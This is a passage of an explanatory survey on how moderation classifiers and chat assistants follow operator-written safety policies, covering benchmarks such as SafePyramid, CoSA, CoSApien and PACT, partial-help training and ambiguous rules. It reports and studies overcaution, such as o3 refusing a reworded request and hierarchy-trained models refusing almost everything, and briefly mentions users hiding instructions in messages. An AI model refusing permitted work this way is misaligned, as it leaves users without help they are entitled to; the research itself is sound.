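Adding an exception is another way to make a strict policy more lenient. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard and other models on policies with and without exceptions. Language models wrote the 1,000 conversations and three policies for each conversation. The simplest policies contain about 16 independent rules. The next level has about 29, including exceptions that can waive a rule and conditions that can make a rule stricter. The hardest policies express similar structures in invented terms, so that a model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

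A model must list every rule that the chatbot broke, usually five to seven. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right. In an easier version of the task, the model judges one rule at a time and receives the exceptions and conditions that apply to it.

| Model | Input | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
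| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| FlexGuard | One rule at a time | 26.7% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the list exactly right when given a whole policy with exceptions and conditions, but it did so 42.3% of the time when it judged one rule at a time. The model can evidently apply many exceptions when they appear beside the rules they modify, but it struggles to work out which clauses belong together. An operator can help by writing each exception directly under its rule.

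DynaGuard-8B did badly even on independent rules, which adds to the doubts raised by the deletion test. But conversation length may explain part of the result, because these conversations average about 13 exchanges, while the median in its training data is two.

An exact match is also a harsh standard because the labels may contain errors. Language models chose the labels by majority vote, and experts agreed with over 90% of those they checked. If each label in a 29-rule policy had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, even a perfect model would match all 29 only 56% of the time. Label errors can't explain why gpt-oss-safeguard fell to 2.0%, though, since it scored 42.3% against the same labels when it applied the rules one at a time.

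When policies contained exceptions and conditions, exceptions were the largest source of error for most of the models that Zhang, He and colleagues examined. A common mistake was to apply an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled it, and overlook details that ruled it out. A model that does this will allow too much under an intermediate policy made by adding exceptions. If the intermediate policy is instead made by cutting clauses, a model that overlooks the deletions, as DynaGuard often did, will block too much.

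## Chat assistants that follow written safety settings

A chat assistant has to write text, whereas a classifier only judges text that already exists. An intermediate policy often calls for a partial answer. Suppose a home-brewing shop runs an assistant, and a customer asks how to turn leftover cider into brandy with a pressure cooker. Distilling spirits at home can cause fires and is illegal in many countries. The table compares four possible answers under three policies the shop might choose.

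| Answer | Strict: don't discuss distilling | Intermediate: explain the principle, the risks and the law, but give no instructions | Lenient: answer in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | right | too little | too little |
| Explains the principle, the risks and the law | too much | right | too little |
| Explains all that and gives instructions | too much | too much | right |
| Gives instructions but omits the risks and the law | too much | too much and too little | too little |

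A test that counts only violations favours an assistant that refuses everything, because a refusal never gives more help than the policy allows. Partial help falls between refusal and full help, and has no equivalent in a yes-or-no verdict. A single answer can also be both too lenient and too strict, as in the last row.

### Training an assistant to help in part

OpenAI used to train its assistants either to answer a risky request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can go wrong. They asked o3, a model trained this way, for the electrical details needed to set off small pyrotechnic charges from a distance. Either a fireworks crew or someone building a bomb might need these details. o3 gave all of them when the request read like an engineering problem, but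 refused outright when the researchers asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious wording.

For GPT-5, OpenAI used a different method. The model first learned from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gave each answer the reward

r = h × s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its compliance with OpenAI's policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose full instructions score h = 1 and s = 0, a general explanation scores h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a curt refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so training favours the explanation. OpenAI also revised its policy to allow such answers. For example, the model may broadly describe car thieves' common methods, but may not give actionable detail.

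Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained to give partial help was safer on requests that could be made for good or bad purposes, and about as safe on the rest. It was also more helpful, and its remaining violations were less serious.

So developers can train a model to give partial help, but this experiment involved only OpenAI's own policy. A model wrote the example answers with the policy text in its input, and OpenAI removed that text before training on the answers. The trained model therefore follows the policy by default, and an operator who wants a different policy has to override it. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a reward model that reads a written safety configuration and returns a graded score. A developer could use it to train models to give partial help under many policies.

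### Two opposed settings

Operators usually give an assistant its policy in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. In *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Gallego (2024) trained two small models on two opposed system prompts, one describing an uncensored assistant and the other an assistant that avoids illegal or harmful content. For each request, a model wrote an unrestricted answer, criticised it, and then rewrote it as a safe one.

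Gallego used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. For a safe answer y₁ and an unrestricted answer y₀, the model's implied probability of preferring the safe one is

P(y₁ over y₀) = σ(β × [log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₀)/π₀(y₀))])

π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the effect. With β = 1, a model that has doubled the probability of the safe answer and halved that of the other has P = 0.8. Training raises P under the harmless prompt and lowers it under the uncensored one.

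The table shows the share of answers that fitted the system prompt, according to GPT-4.

| Model | DPO training | Harmless prompt | Uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | None | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| OpenHermes 7B | Harmless prompt only | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| OpenHermes 7B | Both prompts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | None | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | Harmless prompt only | 1.00 | 0.00 |
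| SOLAR 10.7B | Both prompts | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Training on the safe side alone almost eliminated the models' ability to follow the permissive prompt, and training on both sides restored it. But a model could get these scores by recognising the word "uncensored", and Gallego tested no prompt between the safe and permissive ones. The results fit all four rules that a model might learn from the extremes. The figures are rough, since untrained SOLAR scored 0.65 under the uncensored prompt in this experiment and 0.38 in another.

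Gallego's later paper, *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025), added a middle level, but it tested writing style rather than safety. Large models wrote texts meant to score low, moderate or extremely high on rubrics such as one for unconventional writing. Smaller models then learned to prefer the text that matched the level in the system prompt. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the share of texts at the requested level rose from 60% to 83%.

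The training data included the middle level, so this did not test a new level. The middle level, "moderate", also covered a wide range of judge scores, from above 40 up to 92.5 out of 100. The two models that wrote the training texts averaged 71 and 80 without any rubric, so an assistant that ignored the setting might often have produced moderate texts.

### Controllable Safety Alignment

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, October 2024) goes beyond a single pair of prompts. Its framework, CoSA, trains an assistant to follow "safety configs", which are written descriptions of the content an operator allows and forbids.

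The researchers sorted risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violations. Each training configuration specified which categories were allowed and forbade the rest, in one of ten wordings. They took about 40,000 requests from public safety datasets and paired each with four configurations. The first allowed no risks, the second allowed only some of the risks in the request, and the third allowed all of the request's risks. The fourth allowed at least one risk that wasn't in the request and forbade at least one that was.

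GPT-4o and a copy with its safety training removed then wrote several answers to each request. Each answer received penalty points:

| Feature of the answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Each category of allowed risk | 0.1 |
| Failure to address the request | 1 |
| Each category of forbidden risk | 3 |

One example is a request for help with stealing someone's identity, under a configuration that allows financial crime but forbids privacy violations. Full instructions get 3.1 penalty points and a refusal gets 1. An answer that covers the financial side but reveals nothing about obtaining personal data gets only 0.1, so it would rank above the refusal if one of the two models wrote it. In the training example that Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues print for this request, the preferred answer is a refusal.

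The penalties count categories, regardless of detail. A general remark about violence gets the same penalty as a graphic description if the judge assigns both to the violence category. The data therefore teach an assistant which subjects to avoid, but not how much detail to give on a subject.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred answers and then trained it with DPO on 122,000 preference pairs. They evaluated the model with the CoSA-Score, the average score of its answers. Each answer's score is its helpfulness, from 0 to 1, made negative if the answer does not comply with the configuration, and a refusal scores 0.

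| Model | Familiar configurations: score | Helpful, compliant | Helpful, violating | New configurations: score | Helpful, compliant | Helpful, violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.18 | 24% | 2% | 0.09 | 15% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after CoSA training | 0.41 | 52% | 5% | 0.29 | 43% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 33% | 1% | 0.21 | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4o without safety training | 0.23 | 52% | 24% | 0.14 | 48% | 29% |
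| GPT-4o after fine-tuning only | 0.36 | 56% | 13% | 0.29 | 51% | 17% |

Every model in the table received the configuration in its system prompt. CoSA training more than doubled Llama's score on the familiar configurations and roughly tripled it on the new ones.

Under familiar configurations, 38% of the requests were fully allowed. An assistant that answered those perfectly and refused everything else would score 0.38. The trained model scored slightly higher, and 52% of its answers were helpful and compliant, so it must have given helpful, compliant answers to many requests that were partly or fully forbidden.

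Training only a small adapter, as Zentropi did for CoPE-A, gave less control than training all of the model's parameters. The score on familiar configurations was 0.28 with the adapter and 0.41 with full training.

### Were the new configurations in between?

None of the three new configurations lay between trained ones. One allowed content about illegal drugs, another allowed sexual misconduct, and the third allowed violence and weapons. The researchers had held drugs, sexual content and weapons out of training, so each new configuration required the model to extrapolate to a new subject. Some configurations did lie between other trained ones, but the model had trained on them too. For example, "allow violence" lies between "allow nothing" and "allow violence and verbal abuse".

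The same materials could be used for a proper test. Excluding the three held-out categories leaves five, which can be allowed or disallowed in 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A developer could train on the 12 combinations that allow at most one category or at least four, and test on the 20 that allow two or three. Most of those 20 would be cross-cutting, however the categories are ranked.

Another test, CoSApien, comes closer to testing intermediate policies. It has five detailed configurations written by people, with 40 requests each. One, for a game studio, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs, which puts it between the training configurations, which allowed either all violence or none. Other configurations are stricter than anything in training. One, for a publisher of children's books for Arab and Islamic regions, forbids any mention of alcoholic drinks. When asked for a story about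 someone who opens a bar, the trained assistant wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. A comparison model put beer and wine on the menu, even though its input included worked examples.

A human annotator judged 77% of the trained assistant's answers on CoSApien to be helpful and compliant, and 8% to be helpful but in violation of the rules. The corresponding figures for the comparison model, a version of Llama without preference training, were 64.5% and 23.5%. These results are encouraging for configurations that set limits within a category, but they combine all five configurations and come from one annotator. Only 21 of the 200 requests called for partial help, and the assistant broke the rules most often on those.

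### Tightening and loosening

An assistant with a strong built-in safety standard may apply intermediate policies well if they are stricter than that standard, but badly if they are more lenient. An instruction to be more careful agrees with its safety training, while permission to discuss a normally forbidden subject conflicts with it.

GPT-4o's results fit this description. It gave a helpful answer that broke the configuration in only about 1% of cases, but it made little use of what the configurations allowed. Fine-tuning raised its share of helpful, compliant answers from 33% to 56%. Removing its safety training also produced more helpful answers, but a quarter of its answers then broke the configuration, even though its performance on a general test of instruction following had hardly changed. GPT-4o had apparently stayed within the rules partly because of its built-in standard rather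 than by following the text.

*Jais 2* (2026) reports that a system prompt stressing safety made two Arabic-centred models give fewer unsafe answers. This supports the first half of the asymmetry, but the paper did not test a permissive prompt.

The asymmetry isn't universal among Gallego's untrained models. SOLAR followed the harmless prompt more often than the uncensored one (0.88 against 0.65), but OpenHermes followed the uncensored prompt more often (0.85 against 0.73). Which prompt a model follows more often probably depends on how much safety training it has had.

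Si, Sun and colleagues (*Beyond Static Alignment*, 2026) tested both directions with PACT, an assistant built on Qwen3-8B. PACT first writes down a request's risk category, then looks up the operator's setting for that category. PACT can comply, refuse or "guide", which means redirecting the user to something constructive. The test had 5,361 requests from five categories that were not in the training data, with the setting for each request chosen at random between "comply" and "guide".

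The table shows CoSA-Scores on this test and on CoSApien, without the requests that PACT's fixed limits cover.

| Model | New categories: "comply" | New categories: "guide" | CoSApien: allowed | CoSApien: forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| PACT | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 |

On the new categories, the gpt-oss models used permission much less than PACT did, though they were better at guiding. On CoSApien, gpt-oss-120b used its permission almost perfectly. Differences between the requests may explain this. CoSApien includes requests for things like dialogue in which one game character threatens another, which many assistants would write anyway, while Si and colleagues generated their own requests with a model designed to produce risky ones. An assistant can therefore look flexible when permission takes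 it only slightly beyond what it would usually write.

PACT's written classification seems to matter, since the average score on the new categories fell from 0.56 to 0.23 without it. But these categories, like CoSA's, were new subjects rather than intermediate degrees of strictness.

### What a system prompt changes

A higher refusal rate can mean that an assistant recognises harmful requests better or simply that it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two. They tested 13 models under system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or offering safe alternatives. For refusals, they calculated

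d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The average c was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. At a typical d′ of 2.4, a model would refuse 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the first kind of prompt, and 74% and 4% with the second. All 13 models had a lower c when the prompt stressed refusal. The prompts affected d′ much less, and not consistently.

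This looks like a model that adjusts a single level of strictness. But even a model that read each clause perfectly would have had little opportunity to raise its d′, because the same requests counted as unsafe under every prompt and no prompt moved the boundary between permitted and forbidden content. The experiment also provides little evidence about reluctance to loosen, since the prompts that stressed answering asked for direct answers only where these were safe.

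More explicit prompts made the models stricter. Average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for explicit prompts that also included instructions for doubtful cases, while d′ hardly changed. Some of those instructions were to refuse if unsure, so the models were partly doing as instructed. Even so, an operator who adds detail to a lenient policy may make the model stricter without intending to.

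The sample included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but each answered only 28 to 30 different requests. The results come mainly from ten openly available models.

### Skipping the middle

An assistant might also jump from refusal to full help as its setting becomes more lenient. o3 did something similar when the wording of the request changed. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that asked for safe help instead of refusal raised the share of responses that gave safe help only from 2.8% to 6.8%.

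These percentages understate how often the models gave partial help where it was appropriate. Only about 18% of all requests were harmful, so an assistant that offered safe help with every harmful request would have reached about 18%. The labels are also unreliable. A small language model assigned most of them without seeing the request, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69% of 105 responses. Most of the disagreements involved safe help.

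A model can have a moderate average refusal rate even if every answer is either a refusal or full help. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) describes a numerical control for the strength of safety training, similar in effect to blending the word-by-word scores of a model with safety training and one without. Suppose the model with safety training begins a refusal 90% of the time and the other 2% of the time. Averaging their logarithmic scores gives a refusal rate of about 30%. If both models can only refuse or help fully, the blend will refuse about 30% of the time and answer in full the other 70%. A test of intermediate settings therefore has to examine individual answers.

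Researchers sometimes leave out the requests that would reveal a jump. Si and colleagues excluded CoSApien's 21 partial requests because their automatic evaluators give only safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which are unreliable for these requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests a model refuses. This helps users but doesn't make an assistant go as far as an intermediate policy allows.

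Chatbots also have difficulty with requests that fall under several rules at once. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) tested them on such requests in 30 simulated organisations and found errors in 33.1% of cases. Tests of one policy at a time miss these errors.

### Limits that no setting can change

If written settings could remove every restriction, anyone who controlled the system prompt could use the assistant to cause serious harm. A user might also try to change the settings by hiding new instructions in a message. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues therefore want the company that provides the model to review each configuration and amend it if necessary. End users would receive only the adapted assistant. This arrangement works when the company controls access to the model, but not when anyone can download it and write the system prompt.

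PACT builds fixed limits into the model. The model compares each request with a list of critical risks, including child sexual exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. If the request matches, it gives guidance or refuses without checking the operator's policy. Its training data include settings that would permit these risks, paired with refusals.

An assistant with fixed limits can apply only policies that forbid everything on its list of limits. This matters little if the list is short and almost every operator would accept it. PACT's list is longer and also covers financial fraud and the abuse of personal information. It even applied to some CoSApien requests that the operator's configuration allowed. Si and colleagues left these requests out of the scores for following settings and counted a safe answer as a success. PACT succeeded on 83% of them, so the limits did not always hold,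 though there were probably only a dozen or so such requests.

Training a model to put some instructions above others can also make it refuse too much. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports on models trained with five levels of priority. Those that refused more unsafe requests also refused more safe ones, and at the extreme they refused almost everything. A version with three levels avoided most of this excess refusal. It answered 83% of safe requests, about the same as the model before this training (81%), and refused 83% of unsafe ones.

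Fixed limits are most justified where one wrong answer could do irreversible harm, because an operator's mistake in wording should not be enough to permit that answer. This does not justify a general reluctance to loosen other restrictions. An assistant can refuse to help with biological weapons under every setting and still write a violent scene for a game studio that allows it. Developers should publish their fixed limits so that operators can tell whether an assistant refused a request because of those limits or because it failed to follow the policy.

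## Why intermediate policies can be harder than extreme ones

An operator can write "Block everything sexual" or "Block nothing" in a few words. A policy between them usually needs more. Here is an invented one for a site where people share pictures:

> Block pictures of sexual acts and of genitals. Allow paintings, sculptures and medical pictures, unless someone has edited them to show a real person.

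"Block nothing" requires no judgement about a picture, and "Block everything sexual" requires one. This policy can require five: whether the picture shows a sexual act, whether it shows genitals, whether it is an artwork, whether it is medical, and whether someone has edited it. Its decisions lie between those of the two extreme policies, but its text is more complicated than theirs. Chakrabarti and colleagues started from moderate policies for this reason.

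Moderate policies can be hard to apply because of the conditions people tend to add to them, not just because they are moderate. "Block pictures of sexual acts" is an intermediate policy, and it is short. A strict policy may need a long definition of "sexual" so that moderators know whether a kiss counts.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a model applies each condition in a policy correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would get both conditions right in a two-condition policy about 90% of the time (0.95²), and all eight right in an eight-condition policy about 66% (0.95⁸). A policy with eight conditions therefore looks much harder to apply than a policy with one.

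But a model can reach the right verdict without judging every condition correctly. Under the rule "Block A unless B", the model must judge both conditions correctly when a post meets A but not B, so it is right about 90% of the time. If the post meets both, the model is wrong only when it recognises A and misses B, which happens 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 5% of the time. Most posts on a real platform meet neither condition, and the model gets about 95% of those right too.

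Conditions also differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists how often GPT-4o followed each of 15 writing instructions given alone. It avoided commas every time but wrote the right number of sentences only 73% of the time. Multiplying the eight highest rates together gives 84%, compared with 22% for the eight lowest. One hard condition can therefore reduce compliance more than several easy ones.

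Errors are also often related. A model that misunderstands "sexual act" will misapply every clause that contains the phrase. If a model got eight such clauses all right in 95% of cases and all wrong in the other 5%, its overall accuracy would be 95% rather than 66%. But adding conditions can make a model worse at applying each one, which would push the figure below 66%. The calculation shows why extra conditions might matter, but it can't be used to predict a model's accuracy.

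### Exceptions and negation

Exceptions are hardest to follow when they have exceptions of their own:

> Block pictures of open wounds, unless they teach first aid, unless the patient's face is visible.

A first-aid picture that shows the patient's face breaks this policy. A model that stops reading at the first exception will allow it.

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules of this form on 225 cases about immigration, insurance and an invented law for certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. The researchers ran the other seven cases ten times each, and all 70 times the model rejected an applicant who qualified. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs would therefore not have helped.

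They then tried a longer prompt to correct this mistake. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now wrongly accepted 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. An operator who rewrites a policy to correct one kind of error should therefore also check for the opposite kind.

When Simpson and colleagues repeated the test in April, the model made only one error in 68, although its name and version had not changed. So the failure was not a lasting limit on what language models can do, and a model's test results can go out of date without notice. The researchers have an interest in stressing both points, because they work for a company that offers an alternative in which a language model translates the rules into code and ordinary software applies them.

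Results on the *SafePyramid* benchmark, where GPT-5.5 did worse on policies with exceptions and conditions, also suggest that exceptions take more reasoning to apply. When Zhang, He and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high, its score rose by 5.5 points on these policies but barely changed on independent rules. This score gives credit for nearly correct lists. They also ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work in steps and check intermediate results. On a smaller sample, its share of exactly correct lists rose from 33% to 41% on policies with exceptions and conditions, and stayed at about 58% on independent rules.

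Exceptions probably don't explain all of GPT-5.5's drop, because the policies that contain them also have more rules. Zhang, He and colleagues did not test people on the same task, so it isn't known how much of the difficulty is specific to models.

Negation in the conversation itself caused errors even when the rules were independent. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had denied, or attributed to someone else, as the chatbot's own view. A model that does this will also struggle with a common exception in hate-speech policies that lets people quote an insult to criticise it.

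Models can also be too lenient when rules are conditional. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested models on PolicyGuardBench, where they judge whether software agents have broken a policy. Most errors were missed violations, which often involved conditional rules or limits that apply to several actions taken together.

### Terms with unusual meanings

A policy can give a familiar word a meaning of its own:

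> In this policy, "harassment" means writing to someone again after they have asked you to stop. Block harassment.

The policy allows a vicious insult in a first message and blocks a polite fifth message that the recipient did not want. A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "harassment" will get both wrong.

The best recent models follow such definitions well when the definitions are in their context. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested models on 1,244 human-written questions, each of which gives a word a new meaning. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in only 63.0%. Each question contains one short definition, so these questions are much easier than a policy that defines a dozen terms.

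Models do far worse when the definition is missing. Wu and Xiao also wrote questions about the invented vocabulary of a trading desk and a restaurant group. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of questions about redefined common words, 25% of those about invented words and 15% of those about words with their usual meaning. Redefined words are harder because their usual meaning suggests a plausible wrong answer, whereas an invented word is recognizably unfamiliar. On redefined words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

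A moderation model can miss a definition if the policy is too long for its input. The operator then has to split the policy, which could separate a clause about harassment from the definition it relies on. Some systems instead search a long document for relevant passages, but in Wu and Xiao's tests on commercial contracts, those passages included the necessary definition only 29% to 44% of the time. The safest approach is to repeat the definition next to every clause that uses the term.

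Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on the invented vocabulary from 70% to 97%. Letting the model write its own definition from general knowledge raised it only to 71%. In real contracts, the correct definition fixed only about half the errors. Some of the remaining errors may be faults in the answer key, which a language model drafted. When two other models each checked 20 of the contract questions, they both supported the key on only 13.

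When a prompt redefines a word, the usual meaning can still affect the model even if it answers correctly. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) defines "doctor" as "forest" in the prompt and measures how strongly the model still favours "hospital", which is related to the usual meaning. Stronger associations interfered more, and ordinary accuracy scores can miss this interference. By analogy, "harassment" may be harder to redefine than a word with weaker associations, and the interference might cause errors on longer or more confusing posts.

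Hedged wording in a definition can also make models less likely to apply it. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tested redefined words in translation. Changing "means" to "may mean" cut the models' use of the supplied meaning from 75% to 57%. This is a reasonable response to a weaker claim, but policy writers often use "may include" when they intend a firm rule.

The text a model is judging can also conflict with the definition it was given. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) placed sentences such as "The letter eats crumbs" after a redefinition. A sentence that suggested a different meaning from the one in the prompt could override the prompt. Social network users constantly give words new meanings, often to avoid moderation, so this problem may arise in ordinary posts.

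### Many rules at once

A policy with many rules can be difficult to apply even if each rule is simple, because the model has to keep track of all of them. For example, a marketplace's policy might have 60 clauses covering knives, medicines, concert tickets, live animals and so on.

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) measured this load with rules that need no interpretation. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. Over more than 640,000 replacements, the model could follow about 37 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. When the rules applied as densely as possible, the limit was about 18.

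Kutomanov also reviews tests with more natural instructions. In IFScale, models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report, and the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. In a test by Eliav, almost every answer from five models broke at least one rule once there were 80 rules. That result is less bad than it sounds, because a model that obeyed each rule 95% of the time, independently, would obey all 80 less than 2% of the time.

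These tests probably overstate the problem for moderation, because an assistant writing a report has to satisfy every instruction at once, while a classifier only has to find the few rules a post might break. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports on a safety classifier that reads the operator's rules. With policies of 51 to 100 rules, its 8-billion-parameter version gave the right overall verdict 88.4% of the time and the exact list of broken rules 77.2% of the time. Its accuracy at listing the exact rules did not fall steadily as policies grew longer.

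However, the long and short policies in that test came with different conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. A better experiment would keep the conversations and the relevant rules the same and add rules that don't apply. It would also have to vary the order of the rules, since *LPG* found that shuffling them changes some verdicts.

### Graded words

An exception, a definition or a long list may be hard to follow, but the text usually settles what the verdict should be. Words of degree often leave it open:

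> Block graphic descriptions of injuries. Allow mild ones.

A policy that blocks all descriptions of injuries, or allows them all, doesn't require a word like "graphic", but a policy that sets a limit in between often does. Some readers would call the post "I looked down and the bone had come through the skin" graphic, while others would call it a plain description of an accident.

Such words are common. For Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues gave their models label descriptions that cover "potentially disturbing" imagery and language that is rude "without constructive purpose". Defining a graded word often introduces another. On Yin and colleagues' severity scale, graphic content includes "gratuitous gore", so a reader has to decide what is gratuitous. This may be one reason their annotators found the levels hard to apply.

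Language models also disagree about vague rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took 56 rules from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and asked five other models whether answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations.

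That measure makes the disagreement look large, because one dissenting model is enough to count as disagreement. If each of the five models independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, they would be unanimous in only half of the cases. But they disagreed more than 85% of the time on the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is vaguer than all but a few content policies. By the same calculation, each model would have to depart from the usual reading nearly a third of the time.

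*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found similar disagreement over how to apply a much longer text, OpenAI's published rules for its own models. Three leading models judged whether 5,000 answers complied with the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48% of the answers as violations, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%. Their overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from carelessness.

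### Rules, standards and open questions

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most cases in advance, from standards, which leave more to the judgment of the person applying them. "Do not drive faster than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, and "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard. "Block graphic descriptions of injuries" is closer to a standard, while "Block descriptions of exposed bone, organs or severed limbs" is closer to a rule.

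Even a rule leaves some cases open. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers an ordinary car but may or may not cover a toy car. Similarly, a rule against pictures of exposed bone covers an open fracture and doesn't cover a bruise, but it may leave museum skeletons open if its author never thought about them.

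A model makes a reading error if the policy's text settles a case and the model decides it differently. If a model blocks both the open fracture and the bruise, blocking the bruise is a reading error. If it blocks the skeleton and the reference label is "allow", the policy may not determine which is correct. An experimenter can separate reading errors from cases the policy leaves open by asking several people to apply the text independently. The items on which nearly all of them agree measure how well the model reads the policy, and the items that divide them should have a separate score.

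Courts reduce disagreement about open cases by following precedents and by using accepted methods of interpretation. He et al. tested interpretive methods on the five rules with the most disagreement, telling the models, for example, to read the rule narrowly or to consider its broad purpose. Most methods made the models agree more often than without guidance, though the effect depended on the rule.

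Without guidance, the models usually read rules broadly. But most of them tended to read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, and that rule is closer to a content policy than most of the other rules. An operator therefore can't assume that a model will read every clause equally broadly, and may need to state how to treat doubtful cases.

Another of their methods rewrites a rule until simulated readers with different approaches agree more often about how it applies. This helps find ambiguous phrases, but greater agreement doesn't show that the new text means what its author intended. If all the simulated readers classify museum skeletons as exposed bone, they will agree on a verdict the operator may not want.

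### Whether vague policies should count

Chakrabarti and colleagues require a policy's readers to agree with each other at 0.9 F1, because a vague policy would let the model guess instead of reading it. This requirement excludes the vaguest policies from their claim about "any intermediate position". They reply that the limit may be useful in itself, because policy writers must then state their criteria instead of relying on judgement they assume everyone shares.

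The reply is convincing for a large platform, where thousands of moderators have to reach the same decisions and users want to know the rules. It is less convincing for a small community whose only rule is to be considerate, and whose members trust their moderators to interpret it. Writing about law, He and colleagues similarly argue that clear rules are hard to adapt, while broad standards can handle unforeseen cases if some institution prevents misuse.

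Writing a policy more clearly can also make it harder for a model to apply. To replace "graphic", a policy's author might list six kinds of injury, exempt news reports and medical advice, and define "news report". The new version leaves less open to interpretation, but it adds rules, exceptions and definitions that a model can misread. An operator can compare the two versions by testing both on the same posts.

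### Ambiguity, mistakes and values

When people disagree about a label, clearer wording helps only if the wording caused the disagreement. Someone may instead have misunderstood the task, or may understand the policy and disagree with it. CoPE-A's low score on harassment is unexplained, so we don't know whether clearer wording would improve it.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, developed a way to study these causes using only annotators' existing labels. A language model first lists features of each conversation, such as a mention of a weapon or a follow-up question from the chatbot. For each annotator, software then searches for combinations of these features that predict the label "unsafe". This produces a short list of rules that the annotator seems to follow, which the researchers compare with a list derived from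 experts' labels.

They checked the method on a case with a known answer by telling GPT-4o to label conversations once as an annotator who considers weapons safe and once as one who considers drugs safe. The rules the software recovered differed as expected.

They then applied it to DICES, a collection of 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked a conversation as unsafe because the user had written something harmful, although they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's answer. Others marked an answer as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous instructions, which didn't make clear whether changing the subject was enough.

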